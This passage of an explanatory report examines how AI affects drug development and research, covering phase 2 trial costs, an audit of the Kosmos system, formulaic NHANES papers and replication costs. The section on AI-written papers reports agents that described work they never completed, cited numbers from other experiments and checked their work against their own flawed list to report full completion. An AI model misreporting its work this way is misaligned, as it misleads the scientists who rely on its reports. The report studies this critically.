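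The extra candidates also need patients and money. As at curl, where better bug reports took up more of the maintainers' time, better molecules make more work for the people who run the later trials. Seventeen more phase 2 trials would cost $680 million at the 2010 prices. That could still be worth the money for one or two more drugs, but only if companies can find enough patients, and enrolling them is already one of the main causes of delay.

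Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, thinks the deeper problem is that scientists don't understand human disease well enough. According to Shaywitz, she warns that AI may mostly help the industry "generate failures faster". About a quarter of the drug programmes under way in 2024 were aimed at 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs directed at it. Another drug for one of these targets is now easy to design and may be slightly better than the others, but it won't help someone whose disease has no good target.

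Investors disagree about how soon this will change. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Axios that more data about cells and populations, together with faster regulation, would eventually transform the industry. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help mostly with paperwork and statistics, and much less with running a trial at hundreds of hospitals.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now, because nobody has shown that AI-designed drugs pass phase 2 more often, but there are too few results to rule out an improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 33% to 45% would require results from about 125 phase 2 programmes. The 2026 cancer society count found eight. A better test would compare AI-designed drugs with ordinary ones aimed at the same targets, so that easier biology couldn't explain any difference.

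To learn sooner whether a drug is working, researchers would need an earlier sign, such as a substance in the blood that reliably predicts how patients will do a year later. Koller and Shaywitz both want more research on such measures, and AI could help to find them. But researchers can prove that an early sign predicts the later outcome only by following patients until they have measured both. Shaywitz, who once worked on this at Merck, adds that a company that funds this research can't easily stop its competitors from benefiting too, so public funders and charities may have to pay for much of it.

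## AI-generated research findings and the cost of replication

Drug trials take years because patients' diseases progress slowly. Many other findings come from existing data, so an AI system can analyse the data, read the related papers and write up its conclusions in less than a day. People may then need weeks to check the report, and testing whether a result replicates in new data can take years and require a laboratory.

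### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is an AI system from the group that built Robin, which suggested ripasudil for macular degeneration. A scientist gives it a dataset and a question, and it works for up to 12 hours, running analyses and literature searches in parallel. It then writes up three or four discoveries, linking each statement to the code or paper behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run.

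To measure the accuracy of Kosmos, researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could read the report but not the code or papers Kosmos had cited. For a statement about data, they wrote their own analysis and marked the statement as supported if the result agreed with its central idea, even if the numbers differed. For a statement about the literature, they searched for papers themselves. For a synthesis, which interprets several findings together, they judged only whether it was a reasonable inference, assuming the findings behind it were correct.

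The published percentages correspond to the counts below. The intervals treat the statements as a random sample.

| Kind of statement | Graded | Accurate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 (57.9%) | 36–77% |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues call the graders independent, but they list nine of the paper's authors as evaluators of Kosmos's output, so some graders may not have been outsiders.

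One refuted synthesis was about mice whose brains had cooled. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fat in these mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos took this as a sign that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The grader doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially since untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and didn't differ reliably from either group. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

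A report's main conclusion is usually a synthesis, so it can be wrong even if most of the report is right. Suppose a conclusion depends on three data analyses, one statement from the literature and one inference that joins them. These five statements have an average accuracy of 79%, the same as Kosmos's overall score. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579 = 0.30

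The conclusion therefore has sound support only 30% of the time. It might still be true for other reasons, and errors probably cluster in certain reports, which would make the others more reliable. But even a perfect inference would raise the figure only to 51%, because the four findings behind it can also be wrong.

At Kosmos's overall accuracy, about five of the roughly 25 claims in each discovery would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for an analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At that rate, checking the data and literature claims would take about 29 hours per discovery, or two to three weeks for a whole run. That is much less than the six months of work that groups who tried Kosmos thought a run had saved them, but far more than the 12 hours a run takes.

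Some checks require much less work. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos chose with random ones. Kosmos had proposed that the activity of five DNA repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, the correlation was slightly negative, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong.

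Another hypothesis named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than chance, but the other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only about one random gene in 250 could match. The last hypothesis, a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer will return, did well on one measure and unremarkably on another. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, and the test reused the data that Kosmos had analysed. But the test did show that a simple comparison can reveal when a convincing story is based on noise.

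### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The largest audit of AI-written papers in 2026 was *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to say what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, given these requirements and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements.

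More worryingly, 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed a check of whether the paper accurately described the work behind it. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded results, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't completed. Many had more than one of these faults.

A paper failed if it broke a single integrity rule. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 98% of the rules, but only 11 of its 15 papers met all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol met 89% of the rules, and six of its papers met all of them. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many but ranked the developers in the same order. The 84% figure is therefore rough, but both judges found many faulty papers.

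Agents often missed their own mistakes because they checked their work against the same faulty plan. Claude Fable 5, for example, intended to run a set of experiments at two sizes but left four of them off its list. It then wrote a program that used the same list to check that every experiment had run, and the program reported that 41 of 41 were complete.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers by hand, from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

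Their own program also compares the text around each number with the description of the result. It certified 85 numbers, and people agreed with 78 of them (92%). But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were fine too. It can save a human checker some work, but its failure to certify a number is weak evidence of an error.

AI-written papers can report correct numbers and still draw unsupported conclusions. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a hand audit of five AI-written papers in which the numbers were almost always right, but some claims covered more methods or settings than the experiments had tested. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and $3,000 to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, partly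 because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

AI agents can do much better on a narrow question with good instructions. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) had an agent determine how the carbon layers were stacked in two graphene devices. Both of its answers matched those an expert had measured and sealed beforehand. The agent chose from two or three possible answers and had a library of the laboratory's own methods. In a further test without most of that library, one model got the answer wrong and another got it right but relied partly on claims its data didn't support.

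### Formulaic papers from public health data

Some authors have sent journals large numbers of findings that take little work to produce. Many use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which is based on interviews and examinations of roughly 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, and the latest survey has over 700 variables.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 NHANES papers that linked a single predictor to a single health condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

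Researchers can test many combinations of variables and publish only the ones that give statistically significant results. With 700 variables, there are about 245,000 pairs. If none of them were really related, about 12,000 would pass the usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05, by chance. A paper about one of those pairs looks sound by itself because the reader can't see how many others the authors tried.

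Suchak and colleagues illustrated this with 28 papers on depression, each of which reported a different significant association or a new analysis of an old one. They treated the papers as one study with 28 tests and applied a standard correction. Apart from an adjustment that keeps the results in order, it is

corrected p = p × 28 × 3.93 ÷ rank

The rank is the result's position when all 28 p-values are ordered from smallest to largest, and 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28. The link between muscle mass and depression had a p-value of 0.008 and a rank of 15, which gives a corrected value of 0.059, so it is no longer significant. After the correction, only 13 of the 28 results remain significant.

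The other 15 associations need better evidence, though they may still be true. The correction may be too lenient, because it counts only published tests. If the researchers also ran hundreds of tests they never reported, fewer than 13 associations should survive.

Choosing which years to analyse gives authors still more chances to find an association. Of 14 papers about a particular measure of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of these linked it to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available for 1999 to 2020. An author may have a good reason to leave out some years, but Suchak and colleagues found that papers often didn't give one.

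Many papers also repeat one another. For *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) used a program to match predictors and conditions in the titles of NHANES papers, then read the titles and abstracts of the matches. They identified 411 papers that examined the same link in much the same population as another paper. The link between kidney disease and a diet and lifestyle score appeared six times in a year. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of NHANES papers only doubled.

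These counts don't show that AI wrote the papers, though Maupin and colleagues showed that it could have. They used chatbots to rewrite three published papers with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and all three passed a leading plagiarism checker. But the number of single-predictor papers had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November. Free software for downloading and analysing NHANES data was available before then, so chatbots can't explain how the surge began. They may well have helped it grow, since writing the text was the main task left to automate.

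The papers can mislead people who judge a finding by how often it appears. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that linked low vitamin D to depression in NHANES. A more careful analysis had found that the link disappears after accounting for diet and whether people can afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the careful one had two.

Journals have begun to respond. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) write that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and suggest how editors and reviewers can recognise the pattern. The *Journal of Global Health* now has reporting guidelines for papers that use open health data, to prevent duplicates and the misuse of statistics. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such measures by individual publishers have diverted weak papers to other journals or datasets instead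 of stopping them.

Data providers could also ask users to state their question in advance. This would address the problem more directly than controlling access, because it would show how many tests lay behind each published result. NHANES doesn't require users to register or to report what they tested. UK Biobank, a large British health database, reviews applications for access, but that isn't enough, since it has had its own wave of weak papers.

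### What a replication costs

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology illustrates how difficult it is to repeat laboratory work. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but completed only 50 experiments from 23. Only four of the 193 experiments had publicly accessible data for calculating the size of the original effect, and no paper described its experiments fully enough to repeat them without asking the authors.

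Some experiments went wrong even with a detailed plan. The Reproducibility Project published plans for 29 papers but did not finish the work on 11 of them, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*. For four of the 11, the team started experiments but had to stop without any result.

The project took about eight years and cost roughly $2 million, or about $40,000 per completed experiment and $87,000 per paper. The experiments tested 158 separate effects, at about $12,700 per effect. These figures include money spent on experiments the team never finished, which a realistic budget should also cover.

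*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. Smaller effects also make future work more expensive, because the sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. An effect that is 85% smaller needs a sample about 44 times as big.

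The SCORE programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, applied three different checks to research in the social and behavioural sciences. It involved 865 researchers, and the Center for Open Science summarises the results as follows:

| Check | Data | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | About half of claims matched precisely, and about three-quarters at least roughly |
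| Robustness | Same | Different | About a third of new analyses gave nearly the same effect, but most led to the same conclusion |
| Replicability | New | Same question | About half of claims held up, with effects typically less than half as large |

The last row comes from attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The "about half" figure depends on how successful replication is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) uses 13 definitions, which give replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

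The results of the three checks were only modestly correlated, so the quality of a paper's code is only a weak guide to whether its finding will recur. This matters because AI has become good at the first two checks but can do little about the third when nobody has collected new data.

### What AI agents can repeat

AI agents can rerun a published analysis for a few dollars. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a social science paper's data and code reproduce its published results, at an average cost of $1.67 using GPT-4o. Its code ran in 72% of cases, but its judgements were less reliable. They were right only 40 to 43% of the time when a cheaper model handled any one of the system's three stages, and somewhat more often with the full system. GPT-4o is an old model, so current agents should have fewer problems.

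Some benchmarks test only part of what a checker needs to do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) introduces 221 tasks from 54 papers. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The tasks are therefore a fair test of whether an agent can run other people's code, but they can't show whether it would notice a paper whose results don't match. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tests that skill more directly by asking agents to assess 112 papers that people have already checked, some of which have problems.

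Trying alternative analyses costs more but can reveal more. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents tested how much the main results of ten published studies in management, finance and related fields depended on the original authors' choices. The agents took two to five hours per paper, at a median cost of $56. At that price, checking which results in all 341 single-predictor NHANES papers depend on a particular choice of years would cost about $19,000.

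The agents can only vary choices that the data allow. Published files often leave out people or records that the authors had excluded. For one of the ten papers, the researchers rebuilt the outcome from public records, which let them examine those earlier decisions too. A result that changes under another reasonable analysis isn't necessarily wrong, so an expert still has to decide which analysis is best.

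*ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can replicate findings with new data. In each of its 39 cases, an agent has to find suitable data, plan the analysis, run it and interpret the result. Agents were fairly good at designing and running the analysis, but they struggled to find the data. If an agent finds none, it can't complete the replication unless someone collects new data.

| Check | New data | Approximate cost per paper |
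|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code (PaperRepro) | No | $1.67 |
| Try other analyses (*When AI Analysts Disagree*) | No | $56 |
| Repeat the experiments (cancer biology project) | Yes | $87,000 |

A replication by online survey would cost far less than one with mice. AI could help write the missing protocols and analyse the results, but even free AI labour would barely reduce the cost of a laboratory replication, because somebody still has to buy the cells and animals and wait for them to grow.

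Sometimes the new data needed for a replication already exist. NHANES recruits new participants for every survey, and it released its 2021–2023 data in September 2024, after most of the 341 papers had appeared. Testing the papers' claims on these participants would be a real replication and would cost about as much as a reanalysis. It would expose many chance findings, but not mistakes that recur in every survey. For example, the link between vitamin D and depression might well appear again, because poor diets still affect both.

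Mitchener and colleagues used existing data to check one of Kosmos's discoveries, that certain brain cells in ageing mice lose the activity of a group of protective genes. They had an AI agent repeat the analysis five times on the original data, and it agreed each time. That is weak evidence, because the same system could easily make the same mistake five times. Much better support came from data that another group had collected from different mice, which showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

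### Choosing what to replicate

Because replications are so expensive, it would help to know beforehand which claims are likely to fail. One way to estimate this is a prediction market, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of success at about 70%. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 replications from four projects and found that markets had predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Asking researchers for their estimates worked almost as well.

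In SCORE, people and computer programs made predictions on a much larger scale. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes the human experts as reasonably accurate, while the Center for Open Science says that both kinds of prediction were only modestly related to the results. An accuracy of about 73% fits both descriptions. If half of all claims replicate, guessing would be right half the time, so the forecasts are useful but still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

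Suppose a funder has $2 million, enough to try to replicate 23 cancer papers, and half of the candidate papers would fail to replicate. If the funder chose papers at random, it would find 11 or 12 failures. If it chose only papers that forecasters expected to fail, and those forecasts were right 73% of the time, it would find about 17, roughly five more for the same money.

But exposing as many failures as possible isn't always the best aim. Replicating an obscure result that forecasters are nearly certain is false will teach people little and affect nobody. By Zong and Zhang's formula, the money should go instead to a claim that experts disagree about and that a clinical trial or public policy depends on.

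Forecasts of whether a finding will replicate may be less accurate for AI-written findings. The SCORE papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, before chatbots could write them, and had all passed peer review at well-known journals. A forecaster could consider the sample size, the strength of the evidence and perhaps the authors' reputation. An AI report still gives a sample size, but Kosmos's p-values mean less when nobody knows how many analyses it tried first, and the authors' reputation may reveal little about the system they used. To test the forecasts, forecasters would have to make predictions about a random sample of AI findings, and somebody would have to pay for enough replications to find out how often those predictions were right.
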